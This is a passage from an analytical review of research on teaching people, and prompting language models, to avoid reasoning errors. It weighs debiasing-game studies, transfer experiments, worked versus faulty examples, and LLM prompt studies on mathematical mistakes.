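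Students took the test in a different class, with a different teacher, and it wasn't on the syllabus. Each student read a business case about a car racing team, modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and decided whether to race that day. The team would make good money by racing unless the engine failed. One graph plotted past engine failures against temperature and showed no clear pattern. A second graph showed the temperatures of the races without a failure, on a different scale. Students had to compare the two graphs to see that an engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold. A student who wanted to race could look at the first graph, find nothing alarming and stop there.

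In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 58.8 percent of the 182 students who had already played the game chose to race, compared with 72.2 percent of the 108 who hadn't. The difference is 13 percentage points, or 19 percent of the untrained students' rate. The publisher's current abstract also gives 19 percent, but one printing of the article gives 29 percent, which doesn't follow from these numbers.

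This is good evidence of the kind that is hardest to get, because the car race had nothing to do with the detective story, the students had no reason to connect them, and the average gap between game and case was 18 days. Still, the result is modest and somewhat fragile. Most of the trained students made the wrong choice, and with groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 25 points.

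Students in Sellier and colleagues' study picked their own session instead of being assigned at random, and were grouped by whether it fell before or after the case. Better students might have signed up earlier. But the effect remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for grades, work experience, English and a short test of resisting intuitive answers, and again when they added admission test scores for the students who had them. They also compared only students who had played within a few days before or after the case, who should be more alike. The gap grew, reaching 36 points among the 50 students who played within a day of the case.

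These checks make a pure selection effect unlikely but don't rule it out. Trained students scored higher on the test of resisting intuitive answers, either because of the game or because they were different to begin with. The adjustments also don't account for which of three degree programs a student was in, and the share of trained students probably varied between programs because classes took the case on different dates. Random assignment would have addressed both problems.

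The game may also have made students more cautious. The right answer was to withdraw, so students who had become more nervous about risk would have looked like better reasoners. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but Sellier and colleagues found that confidence didn't account for the effect. They also found that trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing (1.5 on average, versus 2.1), as one would expect if they were less attached to the tempting option. But trained students didn't write significantly more arguments against racing, as they should after a lesson on seeking contrary evidence. And people may write down their reasons after making up their minds. A second case in which racing was the right choice would have been a better test.

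It is also uncertain whether the effect lasts. Of the students who had played at most 11 days earlier, 56.8 percent raced, compared with 63.2 percent of those who had played six or seven weeks earlier. Sellier and colleagues point out that the difference isn't statistically significant. But the late group had only 57 students, and its 9-point advantage over untrained students could easily be due to chance as well.

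This success involved confirmation bias, which is odd because Swaryandini and colleagues found that bias so hard to change. The game may be better than most lessons because it combines varied practice with personal feedback. Or the result may be partly due to luck or to how students ended up in the two groups. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, which is needed because the study is so important for the abstract-rule view.

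### Errors that the lesson left out

Bishop and Sellier both tested students on errors that the training had covered. But a course can't cover every error, and the evidence so far suggests that learning about some errors mostly doesn't protect students against the rest.

*Cultivating Critical Thinking* (Heijltjes, 2014) reports three experiments with economics students at a Dutch university of applied sciences. The tests covered seven types of reasoning problem. In one type, students judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and some invalid arguments have believable conclusions to mislead them. An example is the argument that Shell is an oil company because all oil companies are listed on the stock exchange and Shell is listed. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because many listed companies don't sell oil.

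In the first experiment, 141 students took a seven-week course on argumentation and negotiation. The course included lessons on recognizing errors in argument, but by itself it didn't improve performance on the seven types of problem. Some students also watched a 15-minute video explaining all seven types, then practiced four of them on a business case. They improved on the four types they had practiced but not on the three they had only seen explained. Another group practiced the same four types after watching an unrelated video and didn't improve on any of the seven.

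The second experiment, with 183 students, found the same pattern, and the gains on practiced problems were still there three weeks later. Students who had to explain their answers to themselves during practice also did better on types they hadn't practiced, a hint of a broader benefit, but this advantage was gone after three weeks.

Heijltjes's third experiment, with 152 students, included problem types that weren't taught at all. Students who got real instruction improved on the taught types but not on the others. They reported putting more effort into the untaught problems than before, and they were less confident of their answers. The lesson seems to have taught them to stop and think, which is part of what teachers hope for, but this didn't help them with the untaught problems because they still didn't know what to think about.

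These experiments would probably have missed a small amount of transfer. The groups in the first one had only 25 to 31 students each, and its test had two questions on most problem types. But they are the right kind of experiment for this question, and they showed no sign of large transfer to untaught errors.

Later work found somewhat more carryover, but its design makes the gains hard to interpret. In *Identifying obstacles to transfer of critical thinking skills* (2021), Lara van Peppen and colleagues taught students to judge whether conclusions follow from premises, using a short video, practice problems and worked solutions. They tested students before and after on three kinds of problem: the taught kind with new stories, the same logic inside a short news article, and Wason's card task, which depends on similar logic but looks quite different. They ran two experiments, one in a laboratory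 with 188 students and one in a classroom with 97. The table shows students' average scores as a share of the available marks.

| Problem | Laboratory, before and after | Classroom, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Taught kind, new story | 42% and 65% | 38% and 65% |
| Same logic in a news article | 25% and 61% | 22% and 52% |
| Card task | 17% and 35% | 17% and 36% |

As a share of the available marks, students gained at least as much on the news articles, which changed the format, as on the kind of problem they had practiced. They gained roughly half as much on the cards, which changed the puzzle. The paper ranks the gains on the practiced problems first, the news articles second and the cards third, but it compares raw points from tests with different maximum scores.

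Scores on the card task doubled, while Cheng and colleagues' students barely improved after a semester of logic, but some of the gain may come from having seen the card task an hour earlier. Neither of van Peppen and colleagues' experiments had an untrained group, because they were studying something else. The students also took the second test a few minutes after the lesson, which had ended with a hint that its principles apply to other reasoning tasks. Earlier experiments with self-explanation, mixed practice and repeated testing had found no transfer to new problem types, and when van Peppen and colleagues compared four practice formats, transfer was the same in all of them.

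Van Peppen and colleagues wanted to know why transfer fails. They gave some students no help on the last two kinds of problem. Others got a reminder that the rules from the lesson were relevant, a reminder plus a request to write the rules down, or a reminder plus a sheet with the rules on it. None of these aids made a significant difference. A hint of this kind was often enough with the tumor puzzle, but here students could have the rule in front of them, know that it applied, and still not see how to use it on the cards.

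This result counts against the idea that students only need better cues. It isn't conclusive, since the experiments could detect only medium or large differences, and students who remembered more of the rules tended to do better on the news articles. The students also knew they were in a study of critical thinking, so a reminder may have told them nothing new. Noticing that a lesson applies evidently isn't enough, though failing to notice is probably still a common problem outside the laboratory.

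The widest kind of transfer is to reasoning in general. *Rational Thinking and Argument Evaluation in Higher Education Students*, a conference report from April 2026, describes a trial with 149 students. One group received training similar to a typical lesson on biases: an introduction to fast and slow thinking, descriptions of common biases, practical tips, and eight practice problems with detailed feedback. The other group learned a reading strategy. Students took tests before and after the training, one week apart.

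The training improved rational thinking by 0.46 standard deviations relative to the reading group. It had no effect on how well students judged whether reasons support a claim, though one might expect that skill to benefit. Both groups improved at this by about the same amount, possibly because they learned from taking the test. Early results from a second experiment, with 108 students so far, are the same.

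The margin of error includes an effect of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the trial doesn't rule out a small benefit. The trial is informative because the two skills were related before the training began. Students who were good at rational thinking tended to be good at judging arguments, with a correlation of 0.30. That correlation doesn't show that improving one skill would improve the other, since some third thing, such as general ability or an interest in ideas, may help with both. The report recommends teaching argument structure and fallacies directly alongside rational thinking, which implies that students learn what the lesson covers.

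### How many studies have looked at real decisions

Very few studies test whether bias training improves decisions in ordinary life. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) searched for research on whether the effects of such training last and transfer. They screened 52 articles and kept 12, all of which tested whether the effects lasted at least two weeks. Only one, by Sellier and colleagues, tested transfer in the reviewers' sense.

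Eleven of the 12 articles tested games or videos. Most of these included follow-up tests after eight or twelve weeks, and training usually still helped by then. But these studies mostly covered the same six biases, chosen for their relevance to military intelligence work, and their follow-up tests resembled the first ones. In one experiment, people who had watched a video that taught nothing about biases were also less biased eight weeks later, apparently just from taking the tests, though they improved less than people who had played the games.

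Korteling and colleagues had a very strict standard for transfer. A study had to observe real behavior in a realistic setting, on a problem that differed from the training in both subject and structure, without people knowing that anyone was measuring it. New test questions didn't count, however different they were from the lesson, and Korteling and colleagues excluded six articles because they had tested only near transfer. Self-reports of change didn't count either. In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, Aczel and colleagues (2015) gave Hungarian students three hours of training. Four weeks later, 58 percent of those who had practiced spotting statistical biases by analogy said they had made some decision differently because of the training, compared with 32 percent of those who had only learned about the same biases and how to avoid them. These answers might reflect better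 decisions or a wish to please the researchers.

By this standard, Bishop's test after 16 months would fail, since students knew they were answering questions about arguments. Fong and colleagues' carefully disguised telephone survey about baseball would probably fail too, because it asked for opinions and recorded no decisions. Korteling and colleagues also searched for articles that use words like "debiasing" and left out studies of better judgment in a broader sense, including Fong and Nisbett's work on the law of large numbers. Their standard is reasonable for a reader who wants to know what happens in real life, but it is too strict for deciding whether training transfers at all. That they counted only one study mainly shows how rarely anyone has run the experiment.

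Korteling and colleagues go further and suggest that people learn a trick for a certain kind of task while the underlying bias stays the same. They argue that the detective game taught only the habit of looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which leaves most of confirmation bias untouched. This may be right, and it would fit the failures on untaught errors. But part of their case rests on misreading the 19 percent in Sellier and colleagues' study as the share of students who showed any transfer, when it is the relative drop in the share who raced. Their doubts about the size of the effect are still fair, because most of the students who could have benefited didn't. Even so, a habit of looking for contrary evidence that carries over from a detective game to a racing team's accounts is more than a trick for passing one test.

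## Whether naming the error helps students more than practice does

The cleanest test of whether names help would give two groups the same cases and explanations but give only one group the names. Nobody seems to have published such a test, but several studies come fairly close by changing one part of a lesson and keeping most of the rest the same.

### Four kinds of practice

*Enhancing students' critical thinking skills* (van Peppen, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the kind of practice matters. In the study, 170 first-year students at a Dutch university of applied sciences were taught to avoid two errors. One is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, as in the argument about Shell. The other is thinking that two things are more likely together than one of them is alone. For example, people may think a man is more likely to be over 60 and have a heart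 attack than to have a heart attack, although men who have heart attacks include those over 60 who do.

All the students watched the same 12-minute video, which included two correct worked solutions. The researchers then randomly assigned them to practice on four problems in one of four ways. Some compared a correct solution with a faulty one and had to find the faulty step. Some studied only correct solutions and explained why they were right. Others studied only faulty solutions and had to correct them. The rest solved the problems themselves and explained their answers.

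| Practice | Taught problems, before | Taught problems, right after | Taught problems, three weeks later | Untaught problems, right after | Untaught problems, three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and faulty solutions side by side | 26% | 48% | 53% | 24% | 32% |
| Correct solutions only | 26% | 51% | 56% | 31% | 32% |
| Faulty solutions only | 28% | 47% | 52% | 27% | 24% |
| Solving problems | 29% | 57% | 62% | 27% | 33% |

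All four groups improved by about 19 to 27 points on the taught problems and kept their gains for three weeks. The differences between the groups were small enough to be chance, both on these problems and on the untaught ones, which were Wason's card task and problems like the one about the bookish stranger. Students didn't try the untaught problems before the lesson, so we can't tell whether any group got better at them. (The published scores for those problems are a third lower than the ones in the table. They appear to count marks out of six, although the analysis kept only four questions.)

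The four kinds of practice may still differ in how well they work. The study had only a 42 percent chance of detecting a small difference, although it would almost certainly have detected a medium one. The tests were also unreliable, because a student's answer to one question was a poor guide to her answers to the others, and this makes a real difference easier to miss.

Still, studying mistakes did not appear to be better than ordinary practice. Students who studied only faulty solutions gained the least and rated the work as harder. They also spent about 14 minutes on it, compared with 8 minutes for students who solved problems. This evidence gives a teacher with limited class time little reason to choose faulty solutions over ordinary practice.

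All the students had the same instruction about the errors, so the experiment tells us about practice and not about names.

### A game with and without lessons on bias

The nearest thing to a test of naming comes from MACBETH, a video game funded by a US intelligence research agency. The player is an intelligence analyst who has to work out who is planning a terrorist attack, where, and how. *Mitigating Bias Blind Spot via a Serious Videogame* describes two versions. In one, players lose points, and sometimes the whole mission, for biased decisions, but the game doesn't teach them about biases. The other has the same penalties but also explicitly teaches the biases and quizzes players on their definitions. A player who fails a quiz sees the definition again and takes another quiz.

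The game deals with three biases. To reduce confirmation bias, it rewards players who look for evidence against their own theories. It also covers the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining what people do by their character while overlooking their circumstances, as when someone decides that a late colleague is lazy when in fact the trains weren't running. The third is the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others but not in oneself.

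The researchers compared the versions with 703 students at two American universities. The students played for 30 or 60 minutes, either once or twice, and took a final test eight weeks later. *Implicit and explicit training in the mitigation of cognitive bias* (2014) reports that players who received explicit teaching knew the biases better than those who didn't, but it is much less clear that they became less biased.

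Korteling and colleagues report that the two versions of the game did equally well on the bias blind spot, although the researchers had predicted that explicit teaching would help. Neither version had a conclusive advantage on the fundamental attribution error. Explicit teaching seemed to help only on confirmation bias, when students also played the game twice.

Even that result is doubtful. The effect of the teaching seemed to vary with how long students played and which university they attended, though this pattern was only marginally significant. One university sought volunteers from all its departments, and 14 percent of its participants spoke English as a second language. The other recruited from its college of management, where the figure was 29 percent. It is hard to say how much of the apparent benefit would appear with other students.

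*Implicit and explicit training in the mitigation of cognitive bias* also reports that the game, when it combined explicit teaching with repeated play, reduced bias more than an instructional video did. This compares a game with a video, so it doesn't show that the explicit teaching made the difference.

Across three experiments on the bias blind spot, players knew more about the bias after the game, but eight weeks later they had forgotten some of what they learned, while the bias itself had kept falling. Players apparently didn't need to remember what they had learned to benefit, although some of the fall may have come from taking the tests several times. The benefit may also be narrow, because the test asked players how prone they thought they were to various biases, and someone can learn to admit to being biased without reasoning any better.

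The explicit version added names, definitions, explanations and quizzes. If all of these together made so little difference to people who were already practicing, the names alone probably made even less. But students in both groups had to match short stories to the names of biases in the tests before and after the game, so players of the version without teaching also saw some of the names. This may have narrowed the gap between the groups.

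### Practice for people who already know the names

Although explicit teaching may add little to practice, it can work much better when practice is added to it. *A Scalable, Versatile Approach for Improving Critical Thinking Skills* (Motz, Fyfe and colleagues, 2022) tested this online with 253 American adults. The first test described six people drawing bad conclusions from evidence and asked participants to explain any problem in their own words. On average, participants gave a fully correct answer to only 2.4 of the six questions, although 85 percent said they were skilled at critical thinking.

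Everyone then read about six named fallacies, including inferring a cause from a correlation and judging a treatment without a control group. They answered seven questions with the definitions in front of them and saw the correct answer after each one. In the next session, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups.

The first group practiced with 28 new cases. In one, a man treats a hundred children for ADHD by having them sit still and watch cartoons. Their symptoms decline over six months, and he concludes that the therapy works. This is the same mistake the mayor made about the street lamps. People had to pick its name from a list that also included a "no fallacy" option. The second group answered psychology questions of the same length that were unrelated to fallacies. The third group had no practice.

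People who practiced spotting fallacies got 1.33 more questions right on a final test, taken without the definitions, than on the first test. Those who answered psychology questions instead improved by 0.46 questions, and those who had no practice improved by 0.41. The researchers estimated the fallacy group's advantage over the psychology group at 0.82 questions, with a plausible range from 0.33 to 1.32. Extra time can't explain much of this difference, because the fallacy practice took about 37 minutes and the psychology questions took about 33.

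Fewer than half of the 601 people who passed through the initial screening finished the study, and some may have quit because they found the fallacies difficult. People in the first two groups had to get five of seven questions right in each set or repeat it. But this rule applied to the psychology questions too, so dropouts seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

This is good evidence that a list of names and definitions is not enough, but it doesn't show that the names are useless, since the practice consisted of applying them. A third version of the practice, in which people described what was wrong with Douglas's conclusion without choosing a name, would have helped to show whether the names contributed.

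The main practice also gave surprisingly little feedback. Participants learned only whether their answers were right or wrong, and had to work out why from the definitions beside the question. Yet Motz told Koenig (2021), in *Improving Critical Thinking May Take Practice*, that learners need to see how and why other people go wrong. Full explanations might have helped more, or right-or-wrong feedback may be enough for people who can consult a good definition.

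*Prebunking via Induction* describes a similar comparison in two ninth-grade honors civics classes. In some lessons, students sorted social media posts by features of misinformation. In others, they were taught those features directly and then quizzed on them. According to the study, sorting made students less susceptible to misinformation. Because the study covered only two classes, it adds modest support to Motz and colleagues' findings.

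Teachers could also warn students about what the errors have in common instead of teaching a list of them. McInerny, Boudreaux and Kryjevskaia (2025), in *Incorporating explicit discussions on the duality of reasoning into physics instruction*, tried this in physics, where many questions have an answer that feels right but is wrong. Their lessons included discussions of the difference between fast, automatic reasoning and slow, deliberate reasoning, and of how the fast kind can mislead people. The discussions had no measurable effect on scores on a standard test of force and motion.

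Students who were better at resisting tempting answers on another test did much better in physics. Resisting such answers may help in physics, but warning students about them apparently didn't teach students to resist them. A student who knows that her intuition about a moving ball may be wrong still has to know which forces act on the ball.

### Explaining the answer without naming the error

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents. Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

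Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) used this puzzle to test very short explanations in *From bias to sound intuiting*. The explanation gives the correct answer, says that many people think it is 10 cents, and shows why that can't be right. It doesn't name the error or tell people whether their own answer was wrong. In their second main study, 47 people received three such explanations, one after each of three problems, while another 43 tried the same problems without any explanation. The test problems had the same structure but different objects and numbers, such as pens and pencils in an office, and measured whether people avoided the error rather than whether they could recognize it.

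The researchers asked for two answers to each problem to find out whether training helps people catch a wrong intuition or gives them a right one. For the first answer, participants had eight seconds, though people in earlier research typically needed more than 30 to solve the puzzle correctly. They also had to remember a pattern of crosses in a grid at the same time, which left very little room for careful thought. They then saw the same problem again with no time limit.

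| Group | Correct quick answers, before and after | Correct considered answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 8.3% and 54.0% | 15.3% and 62.5% |
| No explanations | 5.2% and 11.3% | 6.4% and 12.1% |

Almost all of the improvement already appeared in people's quick first answers. After training, they got both the first and the later answer right 52 percent of the time, and corrected a wrong first answer only about 10 percent of the time. The training mostly improved their intuitions, which is more useful than teaching them to correct wrong ones, because people often decide without stopping to think.

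These gains are much larger than the average effect of 0.26 standard deviations that Swaryandini and colleagues found for lessons on biases, as expected when the test is so similar to the lesson. The gains also lasted fairly well. Among the 34 trained people who returned two months later, 52 percent of considered answers were correct, compared with 66 percent right after training and 12 percent before it.

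Trained people might have learned only a trick, such as halving whatever number comes to mind. To check this, Boissin and colleagues added a puzzle that asks for the price of one ball when a bat and two balls cost $2.60 and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls. The tempting answer is 60 cents and halving it gives 30 cents, but the correct answer is 15 cents. Trained people improved by 27 points on these puzzles, compared with 8 points for untrained people, so at least some of the trained people had understood the structure of the problem. Halving became more common mainly among people whose training hadn't worked.

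But training on the bat-and-ball problem gave no extra benefit on simple arithmetic problems without a tempting wrong answer, or on puzzles such as how long 40 carpenters take to make 40 chairs if four carpenters take four hours to make four chairs. The answer is four hours, though many people say 40. Trained and untrained people improved by similar amounts on both kinds of problem, probably because they were seeing such problems for the second time.

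In *Boosting debiasing*, 120 adults received repeated explanations of three kinds of problem: the bat and ball, problems like the one about the bookish stranger, and problems about whether two things are more likely together than one of them alone. Most people solved the problems after one session, again often with their first answer. Further sessions helped almost everyone, and the gains lasted at least two months.

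These trainings show that people can make large gains without a name for their error. No group received a name, so the trainings don't show whether one would add anything. A supporter of the abstract-rule view might say that a name would have helped where the training failed. People accept the first answer that comes to mind in both the bat-and-ball and carpenters puzzles, and someone with a name for that mistake might watch for it in each.

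McInerny and colleagues' result makes this less likely. They taught physics students about more or less that mistake and found no effect on the physics test. The subjects and tests were too different for a direct comparison, but the pattern makes sense, because explaining the bat-and-ball problem teaches people how to solve similar puzzles, while a warning about first answers applies to far more problems without showing how to solve them.

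### Why wrong solutions seem to help in mathematics

Erroneous examples have worked better in mathematics teaching. van Peppen and colleagues cite several studies in which faulty solutions seemed to help students understand the principles behind the correct ones. These include work by Durkin and Rittle-Johnson on the size of decimals, by Booth and colleagues on algebra, and by Adams, McLaren and colleagues with a web-based tutoring program. But in a classroom study by Isotani and colleagues, students with high prior knowledge learned no more from erroneous examples than from correct ones or from practice problems. Still, the contrast between the mathematics studies and van Peppen and colleagues' own results is large enough to need an explanation.

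Students may need some knowledge of a topic before they can learn from a mistake. In van Peppen and colleagues' experiment, students who studied only faulty solutions averaged 3.5 out of 8 marks during practice, so they often failed to find or correct the error. Those who studied correct solutions averaged 5.1, though on a different task. A student who can't correct a faulty solution may learn little from it, or may even remember the wrong method. Isotani and colleagues' finding suggests that students who already know a topic well don't need faulty solutions.

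The instructions given with the examples may matter as much as the examples. Mathematics studies usually ask students to find the faulty step and either correct it or explain why it is wrong, and explaining is useful in itself. A comparison group that doesn't have to explain anything may learn less for that reason alone. Van Peppen and colleagues asked three of their four groups for explanations or corrections and the fourth for a comparison, so any benefit from thinking about the steps would have been fairly similar across the groups.

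Another weakness of their side-by-side examples was that students had to decide for themselves which solution was wrong, whereas in some mathematics studies students are told. The students finished in less than nine minutes, although they had the most to read, and those who reported the most effort tended to improve the least. Van Peppen and colleagues suspect that some students looked for differences between the two solutions without thinking about the principle.

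Four practice problems may also have been too few to show a difference. In an earlier study with nine problems, the same research group found that correct examples helped students more than solving problems did. With more practice, results might have differed between the formats here too, though not necessarily in favor of the faulty solutions.

It may also help that mathematical mistakes are easy to check. A child who thinks that 0.25 is larger than 0.7, because 25 is larger than 7, can mark both numbers on a ruler and see that she is wrong. Students can check their answer to the bat and ball problem by adding up the prices. The mayor's claim about the street lamps can't be checked this way. Burglaries did fall after the lamps went up, and the correct response is that we don't yet know why.

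Learners don't need an easy way to check their answers to improve, since *Boosting debiasing* also reports gains on probability problems, where the right answer is harder to verify. But someone explained the correct reasoning to those learners. A student who sees only the mayor's faulty argument may not realize that the town should have looked at streets without new lamps, and telling her that the error is called *post hoc* won't show her that.

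## Prompts that tell a model which errors to avoid

The easiest way to teach a language model about errors is to describe them in the prompt. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, tried this on mathematics problems. They first identified the mistakes a model made, then prompted it to check for some of the most common ones.

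### Five questions from 583 failures

The problems came from MATH, a collection that ranges from secondary school to early university level. Yoshida and colleagues gave its 5,000 test problems to Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta released in 2024, and studied 583 that it got wrong. They sorted the mistakes by hand into 21 classes. The largest class, with 77 cases, was applying a theorem that didn't fit the problem. The model also drew conclusions that didn't follow (57 cases) and ignored conditions stated in the problem (53 cases). It misremembered a theorem or formula only 19 times.

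The researchers picked eight of the classes, which cover about half of the errors they recorded, and turned them into five questions for the model to consider at each step. In slightly simpler words, the questions are:

1. Have you picked out every condition in the text?
2. Have you assumed anything that the problem doesn't state?
3. Have you checked that each theorem or formula applies here?
4. Does the result meet all the conditions of the problem?
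5. Is it clear what each step does, and why it is allowed?

These questions are instructions for the learner, like Bishop's rule about looking for a control, and none of them includes the name of an error category. The study therefore tests advice based on common errors, not the labels.

One problem shows how the questions can help. A friend has at least 200 eggs. If she packs them in boxes of 12, one egg is left over, and the same happens with boxes of 13. What is the smallest number of eggs she could have? The number must be one more than a multiple of both 12 and 13, such as 157 or 313. Without the questions, the model answered 157, which is below the minimum of 200. With the questions, it first listed the conditions, then rejected 157 as too small and gave the correct answer, 313.

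Yoshida and colleagues compared four prompts. The default prompt asks the model to reason step by step. The second adds a sentence telling the model to pay particular attention. The third, the coarse prompt, asks only whether each step is logically valid and whether the model has understood the problem. The fourth contains the five questions. Three models answered 4,300 of the MATH problems ten times with each prompt. The table shows the average number of wrong answers, with accuracy in brackets.

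| Model | Default | "Pay attention" | Coarse | Five questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,110.9 (74.2%) | 1,104.8 (74.3%) | 1,102.0 (74.4%) | 1,078.5 (74.9%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 691.7 (83.9%) | 596.2 (86.1%) | 473.8 (89.0%) | 442.5 (89.7%) |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,058.1 (52.1%) | 2,067.7 (51.9%) | 2,067.0 (51.9%) | 2,021.6 (53.0%) |

The five questions did best on every model, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Llama and Gemma gained less than one percentage point over the default prompt. Qwen gained almost six points, but the coarse prompt alone produced 87 percent of that gain. The five questions beat the coarse prompt by between 0.5 and 1.1 points on each model. This difference is the best estimate of what the detailed error analysis contributed, and it is small given that the analysis required classifying 583 failures by hand.

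### Did the targeted errors become rarer?

We don't know whether the five questions reduced the errors they describe. Yoshida and colleagues counted wrong answers but didn't classify the remaining mistakes, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The questions might have made the models more careful in general, which would also have reduced arithmetic slips, though none of the questions mentions arithmetic. The fourth prompt is also longer than the other three. A useful control would be five equally long questions about errors the models seldom make. If these worked as well, the choice of errors wouldn't matter.

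The scoring is another problem. In the final test, an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the official one, so a model could be marked wrong for writing 1 − √2 instead of −√2 + 1. The researchers had removed such cases, and unfinished solutions, when they collected the 583 failures from 5,000 problems. In the final test, however, Llama was marked wrong about 1,111 times in 4,300. The two tests used different settings, but many of those 1,111 answers were probably correct and just written differently. The five questions lowered Llama's count of wrong answers by only 32, and a small change in how it wrote its answers could have done that.

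Qwen's larger gain may have a similar cause. Its number of wrong answers varied much more from run to run with the default prompt (a standard deviation of 72) than with the other prompts (8 to 20). This may be because the default prompt sometimes led to unfinished or oddly formatted answers and the other prompts did so less often.

The study also provides little evidence about transfer. The error classes came from the same collection of problems as the test, and most of the 583 failures were probably among the 4,300 test problems. The researchers chose the wording of the five questions by how well Llama did on another 700 problems from MATH, and they describe no such tuning for the other prompts. They didn't test any other subject, and the model had the questions in its prompt throughout, so this is at most near transfer with a reminder. Qwen and Gemma also improved, which counts in the prompt's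 favor because the classes came only from Llama's mistakes.

### Knowing where the error is

Yoshida and colleagues based their approach on an earlier finding that models were bad at finding mistakes but fairly good at fixing them. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to simple tasks and recorded the first mistake, if any, in each. In one, a model sorting four words alphabetically lost the word "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. GPT-4, the best of the five models they tested, identified the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 53 percent of the time. People without special training almost always agreed with one another about where the mistake was.

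The researchers then used the known location of each error to repair the solutions. They removed the faulty step, had the model rewrite it until it produced a different step, and let the model continue from there. Depending on the task, this corrected 18 to 44 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 5 to 22 percent when they chose the step at random. It also made up to 11 percent of the correct answers wrong.

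This is good evidence that location matters, but the model only got another try at the right place, without a description of its mistake. Yoshida's five questions, by contrast, describe likely mistakes, but the model still has to find out whether it has made one and where.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models still struggled to locate the first error in a student's solution, even when they had a correct solution to compare it with. But newer methods can make use of the errors they do catch. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a method that checks for errors while the model is still writing. On 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B from 62.4 to 68.0 percent. Two smaller models gained 1.4 and 3.0 points. When the checker flagged an error, Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose by 10.2 points, and when it flagged nothing, accuracy hardly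 changed. These results connect the improvement to the errors the method was supposed to fix, and Yoshida's study lacks evidence of this kind.

### Adding the label

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested labels more directly in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 turn correct solutions into 1,800 faulty ones, each with a single mistake of one of nine types, such as a calculation error, a missing step or a unit conversion error. Models then had to correct the solutions, with or without the name of the error type in the prompt. The table shows results for the half of the solutions that were for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Its first column comes from a separate task, in which the models only had to judge whether a solution contained an error.

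| Model | Noticed an error | Corrected it without the label | Corrected it with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93% | 90% | 92% |
| GLM-4 | 85% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 30% | 48% |
| Gemini Pro | 22% | 12% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B | 54% | 7% | 7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 17% | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues report that labels improved correction by an average of 47.9 percent in relative terms, not percentage points. Much of the gain came from Gemini Pro. GPT-4 barely improved, and the two small Llama models couldn't use the labels.

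The labels may have helped mainly by revealing that there was a mistake to find, since every solution in this test was wrong. Gemini Pro detected very few mistakes without labels and gained the most from them, while GPT-4 already detected nearly all the mistakes and had little to gain. To separate this effect from that of naming the error, the researchers would have needed a third prompt that disclosed an error without giving its type. Likewise, a student who finds "post hoc" written in her margin learns that her argument is bad even if she has forgotten what the term means.

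Labels of this kind also have limited use outside an experiment. Someone has to know which error the model has made before they can name it, and by then they could probably correct it themselves. To avoid errors in new work, the model needs advice it can use before it makes them.

### Lessons, explanations or just the mistakes

*In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (Zhang, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) had models write such advice for themselves. The researchers had the model try a few example problems, usually three, 15 times each. They then showed the model its wrong answers beside the correct solution and asked it to explain what went wrong and draw a general lesson. One lesson was to calculate with full precision and round only at the end. The researchers put these lessons in the prompt for new problems, either in full or condensed into about five points.

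GPT-4 improved from 72.1 to 79.6 percent on DROP, a test of reasoning about written passages, but by only 1.0 point on MATH and 0.6 on GSM8K. GPT-4-turbo, a newer version, gained 0.2 points on DROP with the full lessons and lost 3.4 with the condensed ones. Llama-2-70B did worse with lessons than without them on both mathematics tests, even when GPT-4 had written the lessons. Zhang and colleagues concluded that Llama-2-70B didn't follow the lessons. The lessons seem to have helped some models on some tasks, but the study can't show that the mistakes were necessary, because it didn't include lessons drawn from correct solutions alone, which might have worked just as well.

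Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, came closer to isolating the effect of explaining errors. They gave seven models three versions of a prompt containing eight example problems. One version showed only correct solutions. Another showed a wrong solution, marked as incorrect, followed by a correct one. The third also explained what was wrong and how to fix it. The models then solved new mathematics problems, judged whether solutions were right, and corrected wrong ones.

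The prompt with wrong and right solutions but no explanations scored higher than the one with explanations in 88 percent of the comparisons. On new problems, it scored an average of 1.9 percentage points higher than the prompt with explanations and 1.6 points higher than the prompt with only correct solutions. Its extra length doesn't seem to explain its lead over the correct-only prompt. When Alazraki and colleagues added six more correct examples to that prompt to make the two equally long, the prompt with wrong and right solutions still scored higher more than 80 percent of the time.

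One possible reason the explanations in the prompts made things worse is that the models didn't need them. Human graders rated 300 explanations that the models wrote, on a scale from 0 to 2. Models that had seen only correct solutions averaged 0.68, those that had seen only the pairs averaged 0.98, and those that had also seen explanations averaged 1.01. Apparently the models could work out what the wrong solutions had in common with the new ones without being told. An explanation that adds nothing may still do harm if it draws the model's attention to details that don't matter in the next problem. Another possible reason is that some of the explanations in the prompts, which GPT-4 wrote, were not very good.

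But the advantage was small on average, and it didn't hold in every case. The model Command R solved 77.6 percent of the problems in one collection when given only correct examples, but 70.1 percent when also given wrong ones. The study covered only mathematics, where a model can compare two solutions line by line and find where they differ, which is harder to do with an argument like the mayor's.

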